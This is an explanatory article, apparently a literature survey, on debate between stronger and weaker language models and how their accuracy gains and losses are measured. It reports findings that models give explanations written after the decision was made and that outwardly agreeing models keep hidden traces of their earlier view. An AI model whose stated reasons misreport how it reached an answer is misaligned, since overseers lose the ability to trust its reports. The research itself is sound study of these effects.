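# Debate between a stronger and a weaker language model: what each gains and loses

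## How a debate between unequal models runs and how its effects are measured

Multi-agent debate is a method of answering questions with several language models. Each model answers alone, then reads the others' answers and answers again, sometimes for several rounds, before the final answer is chosen by vote. Researchers use it mainly to raise accuracy on mathematics, science and factual questions. It needs only the models' text output, with no training or access to their internals. Many debates use copies of a single model. When the models differ in ability, the weaker one may drop a wrong answer after reading a better solution, and the stronger one may abandon a right answer after reading a worse one. Both can happen in the same debate, and a single accuracy figure for the group will not show that they did.

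The word "debate" covers two designs. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In this design, each debater usually defends a side, and the measure of success is whether the judge ends up right. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), several copies of a model read one another's work and try to settle on a common answer. Because no model has a side to defend, changes in their answers are themselves worth measuring.

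### From first answers to final vote

The models that debate one question together form a panel. In round 0, every model answers without seeing the others' responses. In round 1, the program running the debate pastes the other models' responses, usually with their reasoning, into each model's prompt and asks for an updated answer. Further rounds repeat this step with the newest responses, and at the end a majority vote normally decides the panel's answer. The models' weights stay fixed throughout, and only the text in the prompt changes between rounds.

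Du and colleagues give an example in which two copies of a model count the gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. The other sets up a faulty equation, tries a few values and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepts the 140 rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. It reaches 595 only after a second reading. Measuring accuracy after one exchange would have shown one wrong answer replaced by another, even though the second copy had already corrected the number of rubies.

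Debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, against 75.0% for a plain vote among copies and 67.0% for one copy alone. Debates ran longer when the prompt told each model to treat the others' opinions as "additional advice" than when it asked for an answer based on them. Later studies use their own prompts. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, show each model both previous answers, including its own, under neutral labels. The prompt asks the model to pick the right one, or to write a new solution if both are wrong. A weaker model given such a prompt isn't told that its peer is better at math, so it can judge the answers only by their text.

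In the procedure just described, all models speak at once. They can also speak in turn, each reading everything said so far, which changes what an experimenter can measure. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model speak in a fixed order for four rounds, twelve messages in all. Only the first message is independent, because the other models read earlier messages before giving their opening answers. This leaves no true round 0 to compare with, so Xu and colleagues put the same questions to each model separately and used those standalone answers as the starting point.

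### Which model is the stronger one

A model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested open models on 262 of the harder problems in the MATH-500 collection. Llama-70B scored 44.2%, while Qwen-7B, a tenth of the size, scored 58.7%. Qwen-72B scored 66.5%, slightly below the much smaller Gemma-3-12B at 67.8%. Some of these differences may have little to do with mathematical ability, because the scoring program counts an answer as wrong when it cannot find or parse it. That is a further reason to measure accuracy under the conditions of the debate rather than infer it from a model's name.

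The stronger model is the one with the higher accuracy when both models answer the same questions alone. For each message, the peer is the model that wrote it, and the receiver is the model that reads it and may change its answer. The capability gap is the peer's accuracy minus the receiver's, in percentage points, so it is positive when the receiver is the weaker model and negative when the receiver is the stronger one. The gap's size or sign can change with a different set of questions.

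The accuracy gap between the models doesn't show how many questions only the weaker one gets right. Suppose the stronger model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and the weaker gets 50, a gap of 20 points. If the stronger model also gets all of the weaker's 50 right, the weaker has no correct answer to contribute. If both are right on only 35 questions, the weaker alone is right on 15, and choosing the correct answer whenever either model has it would score 85.

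### Four things that can happen to an answer

Comparing each answer before and after an exchange gives four possible transitions: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Because the two rates are shares of different sets of answers, subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number.

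In a hypothetical debate, two models answer 100 questions each and then read each other's answers. Both have a recovery rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 10%.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in round 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Lost (10% of the right answers) | 8 | 4 |
| Gained (30% of the wrong answers) | 6 | 18 |
| Right in round 1 | 78 | 54 |

Subtracting the rates would suggest a healthy 20-point surplus for both. In fact the stronger model loses two questions and the weaker gains fourteen. With *A* for initial accuracy, *r* for the recovery rate and *c* for the corruption rate, the change in accuracy is

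(1 − *A*) × *r* − *A* × *c*

and it is zero where *A* = *r* / (*r* + *c*), here 75%. A model that starts above that line loses and a model that starts below it gains. The stronger model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair, so it needs a much lower corruption rate than the weaker model merely to stand still.

It is easy to compare corruption and recovery rates without weighting them by how many answers were right or wrong to begin with. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of a small model. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions, they report a corruption rate of 12.9% and a recovery rate of 18.9%, and they call the exchange constructive for the individual models. Because the panel's vote did worse than a control without peers, they conclude that the voting must be at fault. But the model got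 about 60% of these questions right, so losing 12.9% of the right answers took away about 7.7 points, and correcting 18.9% of the wrong ones added about 7.6. The individual models therefore gained almost nothing that the vote could have lost. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, the same model's rates (6.9% and 18.8%) do show a net gain after weighting.

Authors also use the label "wrong-to-wrong" differently. Some include every answer that was wrong both before and after the debate, whether or not it changed. Others count only cases where one wrong answer replaced another. Qiao and colleagues define a flip ratio that excludes these replacements and counts only changes between right and wrong. By that measure, pairs of stronger models flipped less than pairs of weaker ones, and mixed pairs fell in between. But because the flip ratio adds recoveries to corruptions,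 a low value can mean that models resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice.

Recovery also depends on whether any peer has the right answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five copies of GPT-4o on questions where the copies disagreed. Among wrong answers that persisted when the model tried again, 49.2% were cases where no peer had the right answer. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect a lack of correct peers rather than a receiver that rarely accepts corrections. Reception removes this ambiguity by measuring how often the receiver ends up right when it began wrong and its peer began right. In the experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, reception multiplied by the capability gap closely tracks the receiver's gain.

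### Measures of convergence

Convergence means growing agreement among the models' answers over the rounds, whether or not the shared answer is right. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which can be defined in several ways. Bertalanič and Fortuna take the proportion of models that give the most common answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the fraction of initially contested questions that end in unanimity. The rate also depends on which questions are counted. If a panel agrees on 80 of 100 questions at the start and comes to agree on half of the rest, the overall agreement rate is 90%, but the rate on contested questions is 50%. *Relational Priors* also reports how often the consensus on contested questions is correct, which an agreement rate does not measure.

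The number of rounds a debate takes to reach consensus measures its speed, but this figure is only useful alongside the share of debates that reach no consensus. In *Beyond Single Models* (2025), where panels looked for ambiguity in users' requests, debates led by Mistral-7B reached consensus 98.3% of the time, and 64.4% of those agreements came in round 2. Debates led by Gemma2-9B failed to reach consensus in about a third of cases. Averaging only the successful debates would make Gemma2-9B look better than it was, because the average would exclude those failures.

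Xu and colleagues measure influence on questions where the stronger and weaker sides begin with different answers and the panel ends on one of the two. Around 45% of their questions qualified. The stronger side's influence is the percentage of these questions that end on its answer, and the weaker side's influence is the remainder. For example, if 90 out of 200 questions qualify and 60 of those end on the stronger model's answer, its influence is 67%. This percentage does not measure correctness, because a stronger model could have high influence by persuading well when it is right or by persuading equally well when it is wrong.

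All these measures treat a model's answer as a single fixed thing. Ask a model the same question ten times, however, and it may give two or three different answers. Qiao and colleagues therefore sample each model repeatedly in the same debate context and work with the distribution of its answers. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and a model that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of one bit. Write *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for the distributions of the *n* models and *p̄* for their average. Then

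H(*p̄*) = JSD(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) + (1/*n*) × [H(*p*₁) + … + H(*p*ₙ)]

The left side is the total uncertainty of the panel. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures disagreement between models. It is zero when all the models have the same distribution and grows as their distributions become more different. The last term is the average instability within each model. Qiao and colleagues call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty and the instability aleatoric uncertainty. These names are an interpretation, but the equation itself follows exactly from the definition of the divergence.

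Suppose the right answer is 12 and the only other answer the models give is 15. Before the debate, the stronger model answers 12 90% of the time and the weaker model does so 30% of the time. The first row of the table breaks down the panel's entropy, in bits, and the other rows show three ways the debate might go.

| | Stronger answers 12 | Weaker answers 12 | Total | Disagreement | Instability | Average accuracy |
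|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 90% | 30% | 0.971 | 0.296 | 0.675 | 60% |
| Weaker model comes over | 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 90% |
| Both waver | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 50% |
| Both settle on 15 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Disagreement disappears whether the panel wavers, learns something from the exchange, or is firmly wrong. Instability is higher in a panel that wavers than in one that has learned something, but it is lowest in a panel that is firmly wrong. These two measures therefore can't replace checking the answers.

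Qiao and colleagues applied it to five-round debates between two models on competition mathematics. They paired seven models from the Qwen and Llama families with themselves and with each other. Disagreement generally fell whether the two models were identical or different, and whether the debate went well or badly. Pairs of different models started with more disagreement, so they had more to exchange. Accuracy improved where instability stayed low or declined, and stalled or dropped where instability persisted or rose, often in pairs with a Llama model. The researchers saw this pattern in curves after sorting the debates by outcome, so it describes good and bad debates better than it predicts them. The estimates are also rough. The main text gives five samples per model and the appendix gives sixteen, and with as few as five, two identical models will often appear to disagree by chance.

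Qwen2.5-3B, debating with the stronger Qwen3-4B, rose from an average of 38.8% in its first answers to 54.8% by the fifth round across five mathematics benchmarks. When Qwen2.5-3B debated with a copy of itself, one of the two copies rose only from 36.9% to 39.8%, so most of the improvement depended on having the better peer. The average gives two 30-question contests the same weight as much larger test sets, so its exact size may be unreliable. On GSM8K, a large set of school word problems, the weaker model rose from 82.8% to 87.3% while the stronger stayed at about 90%, losing almost no accuracy.

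### More agreement, less accuracy

In other panels, agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with a control in which each copy revised its answer without seeing any peers. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.1% agreement in debate and 81.7% in the control, but its accuracy was 60.7% in debate and 66.7% in the control. This compares two procedures rather than early and late rounds of one debate, but it is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to use debate. Lower accuracy did not always come with higher agreement. On GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy was 20.7% in debate and 48.3% in the control, and its agreement was also lower in debate.

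Debate can make a panel slightly more accurate while making its unanimous answers less trustworthy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, using three copies of each. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. For the third, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. In all three, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more frequent than in the control without peers. The most likely explanation is that the third copy joins a two-to-one majority. Among split panels that ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer, and a mistaken majority was the most common source of unanimous error.

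They measure the loss in effective independent voters. If *ρ* is the correlation between the copies' correctness, three copies are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*) independent voters. The result is three when their errors are unrelated and one when the copies always succeed or fail together. After twelve rounds on contested questions, three debating copies were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had reconsidered alone. All these panels used identical models, which tend to share errors even before they debate. A mixed panel may start with more independence, but its members still read each other's answers, so the measure is worth reporting for mixed panels too.

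### What a debate needs to beat

A panel might have one stronger model with 80% accuracy and two weaker ones with 50%, whose errors are unrelated. A majority vote on their first answers would be right 65% of the time. If the models then debate and all converge on the same answers, which are right 70% of the time, the group score rises by five points. Each weaker model gains 20 points, but the stronger one loses 10, and the panel is less accurate than the stronger model was alone. The group score alone would make the debate look like a success. Each model's accuracy before and after the debate shows which models gained and which lost. Comparing the group score with the best-member baseline, the accuracy of the strongest model answering alone, shows whether the debate was worth holding.

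Debate can outperform the stronger model working alone. Across ten pairings of models and four benchmarks, Xu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 62.3% for the stronger model alone and 66.4% for debates in which it spoke last. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the weaker models and how much from extra computation, because the debate produced twelve messages per question and the stronger model on its own produced one answer. A stronger model given several attempts, or a chance to revise, would be a harder baseline to beat.

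Revision alone changes many answers. Hao and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4o to reconsider their answers without seeing any peer's, in 5,200 cases where the question had divided the panel. The copies changed their answer in 37% of cases. Individual accuracy on these questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after solitary reconsideration, and to 45.9% when the copies saw one another's answers and reasoning. More than half of the nine-point gain therefore came from asking again, though without the solitary condition all of it would have appeared to come from the peers. Over the full set of 4,900 questions, the majority vote scored 77.35% both after solitary reconsideration and after an exchange of full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens.

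A fair test of a mixed panel therefore needs a self-revision control. Nilayam and colleagues instead use a panel of copies as their control. They measure the receiver's change in accuracy when one of its peers is a different model, then subtract its change when all its peers are copies of itself. Because the copies also exchange messages, this isolates what the different peer contributes. The controls of Hao, Batra and Bertalanič remove the messages altogether, which isolates the effect of having any peer. If reading its own copies' messages lowers a model's accuracy, as it did for Ministral, a mixed panel can do better than a panel of copies but worse than a model working alone. For deciding whether to use debate at all, the self-revision control is more demanding and probably more useful.

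How often a model changes its answers when revising alone depends on the model and the prompt. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers on a set of graduate science questions when told to answer again, and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On contested questions from a broader benchmark, the rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The control therefore has to use the same model, the same questions and, as nearly as possible, the same words as the debate. As a further check, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed the models some reasoning about unrelated problems. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% with this irrelevant material and 58.8% with its peers' work on the actual question. Some of the irrelevant solutions may have demonstrated useful arithmetic methods, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that debate's effect comes from the content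 of the exchange.

### Copying, persuasion and learning

A receiver that moves from a wrong answer to the right one gets the same score whether it copied the answer or found the mistake in its own reasoning with the peer's help. The difference matters for unequal models because copying limits a weaker model to its peer's accuracy and can lead a stronger model to adopt its peer's errors.

Hao and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish such cases. Starting from the same first answer, each copy of GPT-4o answered again under three separate conditions: with no peers, with the peers' bare answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. They count a change without peers as instability. If the model kept its answer without peers but switched to a peer's answer when it saw only bare answers, they call the change strict conformity. If it kept its answer under both of those conditions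 and switched to a peer's answer only when it also saw the reasoning, they attribute the change to the reasoning. Of the 5,200 cases, 1,687 never changed and 143 fitted none of these descriptions. The rest divide as follows.

| When the answer changed | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On asking again, without peers | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
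| Only on seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only on seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Of the three groups, only changes prompted by reasoning had more corruptions than recoveries, though the margin was small. Copying a bare answer led to slightly more recoveries than corruptions. Another model's answer is evidence about the right answer, so adopting it without an explanation can be sensible when that model is known to be more accurate. The classification is somewhat noisy because it rests on a single trial in which each copy of the model answers alone. A copy that happens to change its answer in that trial counts as unstable, regardless of how its peers affect it afterwards. Hao and colleagues note that the method may therefore miss some adoption of peers' answers when a model's solitary answers vary between trials. They used copies of one model and a single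 exchange, so the effect of a stronger side on these proportions remains untested.

A model can respond to an argument without following its reasoning. In a further test on cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, a single peer gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64.8% of the time when the peer merely asserted that it was correct, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the actual question. The longer messages differed in length as well as content. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to adopt the wrong answer with the generic text than with the assertion alone, so not all models are swayed by text that only looks like an argument. All three models tested adopted the wrong answer more often with the plausible false argument than with the generic text.

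A model's explanation of why it now agrees with a peer is also weak evidence of how it came to agree. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that had just read their peers' messages and forced an answer before they could write any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B's changes of answer in debate, 65.4% were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% of its changes in the control without peers. Much of the explanation that followed was therefore written after the decision had been made. The peer's reasons still had an effect. In a separate test on the same model, the reasoning in a message shifted the answer about twice as much as the bare answer did.

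A model can also change its stated answer while keeping its earlier view in some form. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internals of models that had given in to a majority and found traces of the premise behind their original answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the traces were still detectable in round 3 but fainter, at 0.54 on the study's measure against 0.86 in round 1. That comparison rests on 49 cases. If the finding holds up, the agreement rate counts some compliance as convergence.

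Qiao and colleagues' debates between untrained models, like the others described here, do not change the models' weights. Whatever the weaker model gained from the stronger one exists only in the conversation and is lost with it. To test for lasting learning, an experimenter would have to open a new conversation, without the transcript, and pose a new problem that calls for the same method. With unchanged weights and no stored notes, the weaker model would approach that problem exactly as it would have before the debate.

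## What theory predicts for each side

When two models exchange answers once, most of what each stands to gain or lose lies in the questions that only one of them gets right. Let *u* be the share of all questions that only the stronger model gets right, and *v* the share that only the weaker gets right. The capability gap between them is then *u* − *v*. Let *g* be a model's reception, and *b* its corruption rate when the peer is wrong. This *b* is narrower than the ordinary corruption rate, which also counts right answers that the peer shares. The changes in accuracy are

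stronger model: *v* × *g* − *u* × *b*

weaker model: *u* × *g* − *v* × *b*

with each model's own *g* and *b*.

Suppose the models score 80 and 60 on 100 questions. Both are right on 55, only the stronger on 25, only the weaker on 5, and neither on 15. If the stronger model accepts 60% of the weaker model's right corrections, it gains 3 questions. It loses 3 if it gives up 12% of the 25 that it alone had right, so to come out ahead it must be more than five times as likely to accept a right correction as a wrong one. The weaker model gains 15 questions at the same 60% rate. It has only 5 to lose, so it comes out ahead even if it gives up all of them.

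The factor of five is *u* / *v*, which depends on both the accuracy gap and how much the models' errors overlap. If *u* were 35 and *v* were 15, the accuracies would still be 80 and 60, but the stronger model would need a factor of only 2.3. A weaker peer is therefore a safer partner if it fails on different questions from the stronger model than if it mostly fails on the same ones.

A model that can't tell right corrections from wrong ones has *g* equal to *b*. If both models switch at the same rate, the stronger loses that rate times the accuracy gap between them and the weaker gains the same amount, so their average accuracy doesn't change. The weaker model can gain even if it gives up right answers at a higher rate than it accepts right corrections. In one pair measured by Nilayam and colleagues, Llama-8B gave up 84% of the answers that it had right and Qwen-7B had wrong, while its reception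 of right corrections was 79%. It still gained 3.65 points by this accounting, because Qwen-7B alone was right on 8.0% of the questions and Llama-8B alone on about 3.1%.

Models sometimes revise their answers on their own, and sometimes change them when both are wrong, although the accounting assumes they do neither. On hard mathematics problems, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash read answers from OpenAI's slightly weaker GPT-4.1, and the formula gives it a gain of 1.6 points. After Nilayam and colleagues subtract what copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash gained from one another, the effect of having a different peer is −0.1 points. A wrong solution can also contain a useful step. In five of their mixed panels, the majority ended with the right answer on between 1.0% and 2.6% of questions although no member had started with it. These percentages are small, but the stronger model's margin is also small.

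### What a peer's message is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a message ought to move its reader. Let *A* be the right answer, *B* a wrong rival and *m* the peer's message. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, the rule is

log [P(*A* | *m*) / P(*B* | *m*)] = log [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] + log [P(*m* | *A*) / P(*m* | *B*)]

The first term on the right is the receiver's earlier leaning, and the second is the weight of the message. A message moves the receiver toward the truth when the receiver considers that message more probable if *A* is right than if *B* is right, and away from the truth when it considers the message less probable. Because these probabilities are the receiver's own estimates, a correct but clumsy solution can move it toward the wrong answer, and so can a fluent but mistaken one. Qiao and colleagues derive a log-odds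 update of this kind for debate, treating peers' solutions as noisy evidence, and point out that a model can shift toward a wrong answer even when the solutions it reads contain useful information.

Suppose an 80% accurate model and a 60% accurate model disagree on a question with two possible answers. Their errors are independent, and they exchange only their answers. The stronger model's accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of its answer, while the weaker model's accuracy gives odds of 1.5 to 1 against it. Combined, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the stronger model is right, a probability of 73%. The stronger model should therefore keep its answer and the weaker model should switch, but this requires each to know how accurate the other is.

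In the illustration with *u* = 25 and *v* = 5, the errors overlap, and when exactly one model is right, the odds are 5 to 1 that it is the stronger one. To justify a switch, the weaker model's message must therefore contain something more than five times as likely to come from a peer that is right as from one that is wrong. Five is again the break-even factor. A stronger model gains from a weaker one only if it can find that much evidence in the argument or in its own doubts about the particular question.

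With several peers, the rule adds one term per message, provided that the messages are independent given the right answer. Four independent peers with 60% accuracy would justify overturning the 80% model, because their combined odds of 1.5⁴, about 5.1, exceed its odds of 4. Four copies that make the same mistakes provide little more evidence than one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which applies Bayesian updating to forecasts, notes that multiplying the likelihoods of dependent observations counts the same evidence more than once. This error is easy to make in debate because similar models repeat each other within a round and every model tends to repeat itself in the next.

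### Why discussion by itself may leave accuracy level

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, analyse an idealised model that counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. The model gives each possible answer a weight. To respond, it draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such sets, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. Averaged over the possible sets of probabilities, its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one unit to an answer's weight for every model that gave that answer, including itself.

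Suppose five identical copies each begin with a total weight of 10, of which 6 is on the right answer. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answers are right. The average share of weight on the right answer is then (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 60%. In a single debate, the share can rise to 73% if all five are right or fall to 40% if all five are wrong.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Choi and colleagues prove that each model's chance of being right is a martingale when it equals the average chance among the models it reads, counting itself. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition. Right and wrong answers both gain weight in proportion to how often they already appear, so expected accuracy can rise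 only if something makes each right answer count for more than each wrong one.

By contrast, when there are two possible answers, a majority vote among five independent copies that are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time, and a vote among twenty-five is right 85% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that the vote's chance of being right approaches certainty as independent copies are added, as long as the right answer is each copy's most likely one. They therefore claim that voting accounts for nearly all of the gains from debate.

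Two models of unequal accuracy don't meet the condition for the martingale, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. If the models start at 80% and 60%, each with a total weight of 10, their expected accuracies under the same update rule are 78.3% and 61.7% after one round and 75% and 65% after five. The stronger model loses as much accuracy as the weaker one gains, as also happens when both switch blindly. Choi and colleagues show that the panel's collective belief is still a martingale if all the models read each other and have equal total weights.

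Equal weights are a strong assumption, because a model with a higher total weight is harder to move. If the stronger model has a total weight of 30, it falls only to 79.4% in the first round while the weaker still rises to 61.7%, so their average improves. If the weaker model has the total of 30 instead, the average drops. The most important question for an unequal panel is therefore whether the model that is more often right is also harder to move, and the theory doesn't answer it.

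The claim about voting carries over even less well, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

### What the experiments on voting showed

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and separately five of Llama-3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions. For Qwen, a single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote on the copies' first answers 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. For Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate beat the vote on some subjects, such as commonsense questions, where Qwen scored 85.7% after two rounds of debate and 83.0% with the vote.

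The method used to extract final answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% when Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's extraction method. When they used a fixed answer format and their own extraction method, voting scored higher, at 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the gains in earlier work may therefore have come from debate making the answer format more consistent.

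The paper describes the copies' average accuracy as essentially flat over the rounds, as the martingale predicts. That fits the commonsense questions, where Qwen moved only from 82.3% to 83.4%, but on formal logic its accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series also seems to start after the first exchange, because it opens at 54.0% on arithmetic, where a single copy working alone scored 81.4%. If so, the flat curves leave out the round in which most of the change took place. Real copies evidently do more than count answers, and in these cases that lowered their accuracy.

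Choi and colleagues also tested "heterogeneous" panels, but these were copies of one model given different roles, such as mathematician or lawyer. The roles vary the style of the answers, so these tests provide little evidence about unequal ability.

To show what a bias toward the truth could achieve, they kept every right answer unchanged once a copy produced it. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires the answer key, so they also tried using the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, a copy adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. That raised the average to 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting before any debate. The majority would be an even riskier substitute in a panel where weaker models outnumber the stronger one.

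### How updates could favour right answers

Confidence is one candidate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each answer by the confidence the model states in it. If three of five answers are right and count double, the 60% share in the earlier example rises to 67%. They prove that expected accuracy rises over the rounds as long as confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained theirs to state their confidence accurately and to take other models' confidence into account. The trained Qwen2.5-7B beat the original model's majority vote on all eight tests, some of which overlap, by 0.2 to 3.9 points.

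Those panels consisted of copies of one model, so their confidence scores came from the same source. Weighting unequal models by confidence would work only if a "9 out of 10" from each meant roughly the same thing. A weaker model that is sure of every answer would get more weight than its accuracy justifies.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a different term to the counting model, for each model's private critique of what it has read, so the theory now accounts for the content of arguments. Accuracy drifts upward when this critique favours the truth on average. A stronger model plausibly criticises better, which would raise its reception relative to its corruption, but the theorem assumes a helpful critique and doesn't derive it from higher ability.

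Variety in the first answers helps less. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers from a model and chose the five that differed most. For Qwen, the chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91%. By their analysis, this improves the debate's starting point but leaves the later updates as neutral as before. A weaker partner's contribution has the same limit. In the illustration with scores of 80 and 60, the weaker partner raises the number of questions that at least one model answers correctly from 80 to 85, but a plain count of answers can't identify the extra five.

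### Majorities, shared errors and the case for diversity

Not every theory is so neutral. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets Choi's result beside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a majority vote. There, messages are evidence about a latent concept, meaning the underlying idea from which a model produces its answer. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, use the same device and reach a more worrying conclusion. In their framework, the probability of a new answer is proportional to the sum, over all concepts *θ*, of

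P(answer | *θ*) × P(*θ*) × P(question | *θ*) × P(message 1 | *θ*) × … × P(message *n* | *θ*)

The question contributes one factor to this product, and each message contributes another. Suppose the wording of a problem favours the right reading over a misreading by 10 to 1, and each message based on the misreading is three times as probable under the misreading as under the right reading. After one such message, the right reading still leads by 10 to 3, but after three, the misreading leads by 27 to 10. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, a single concept comes to determine the next answer, and the question stops affecting it.

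A panel of identical models provably becomes static as it grows. The copies all sample from the same distribution of answers, so the second round resembles the first and the most likely concept doesn't change. The more models share a misconception, the lower their expected final accuracy. Adding models may not help, since those trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

Most of these results describe the limit of very large numbers of models or messages, and they treat each message as independent evidence. For a panel of three or six models, they suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. Some evidence supports that direction. Models became more likely to repeat an answer when Estornell and Liu increased its share of eleven responses. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by round 3. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM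 Debates* predicts that a shared bias emerges suddenly once conformity passes a critical level.

A stronger model should take more misleading messages to overturn than a weaker one. If the question alone gives the stronger model odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the correct answer and the weaker one odds of 10 to 1, overturning the stronger takes five misleading messages and overturning the weaker takes three. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found a difference of this kind on logic puzzles. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong consensus 34.4% and 30.0% of the time, while the weaker Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so 3.6% of the time.

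Because debate changes little when the debaters are alike, Estornell and Liu expected diversity of both answers and ability to help. In three of their four tests, debate helped less when the first answers were more alike. But the argument for diverse ability is incomplete, because a panel that isn't stuck can move toward the wrong answer as easily as toward the right one, and a weaker member supplies more wrong answers.

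The problem appears in their own mixed panels. Each panel had three copies of one model and three of another, and debated for ten rounds. The table gives each panel's accuracy in percent under ordinary debate, with the scores for six copies of the first model and six copies of the second in brackets.

| Mixed panel | Yes-or-no questions | School exam questions | Common misconceptions | Arithmetic |
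|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 | 82 (84, 78) | 73 (74, 70) | 56 (63, 55) | 76 (88, 33) |
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral | 83 (84, 82) | 69 (74, 65) | 52 (63, 51) | 56 (88, 19) |
| Llama-3 and Mistral | 80 (78, 82) | 69 (70, 65) | 49 (55, 51) | 22 (33, 19) |

In all twelve cases the mixed panel scored below six copies of the better model, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. On average, the mixed panels scored within half a point of the midpoint between the two unmixed ones, which is roughly what blind switching would produce, but individual panels ranged from 5 points below the midpoint to more than 15 above it. Because these are group scores, they don't show whether the stronger copies lost accuracy or were outvoted.

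Estornell and Liu then pruned repetitive and irrelevant responses and had a model correct misconceptions in the rest. Most mixed panels improved, but only one of the twelve, GPT-3.5 with Mistral on yes-or-no questions, beat both unmixed panels that had the same pruning and correction. These results support their case for diversity of answers better than for diversity of ability. Wynn and colleagues later reported that mixing models of different ability can lead them to switch from right answers to wrong ones.

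## Experiments with mixed groups: one finding harm, one finding gains on both sides

Two experiments with models of unequal ability reached opposite conclusions. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate often made a group less accurate, even when its stronger members outnumbered the weaker ones. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, found that both members of an unequal pair gained, and that the weaker one gained more. The two teams used different models, questions and debate rules, so the difference in results could have several causes.

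### Three models in groups of three

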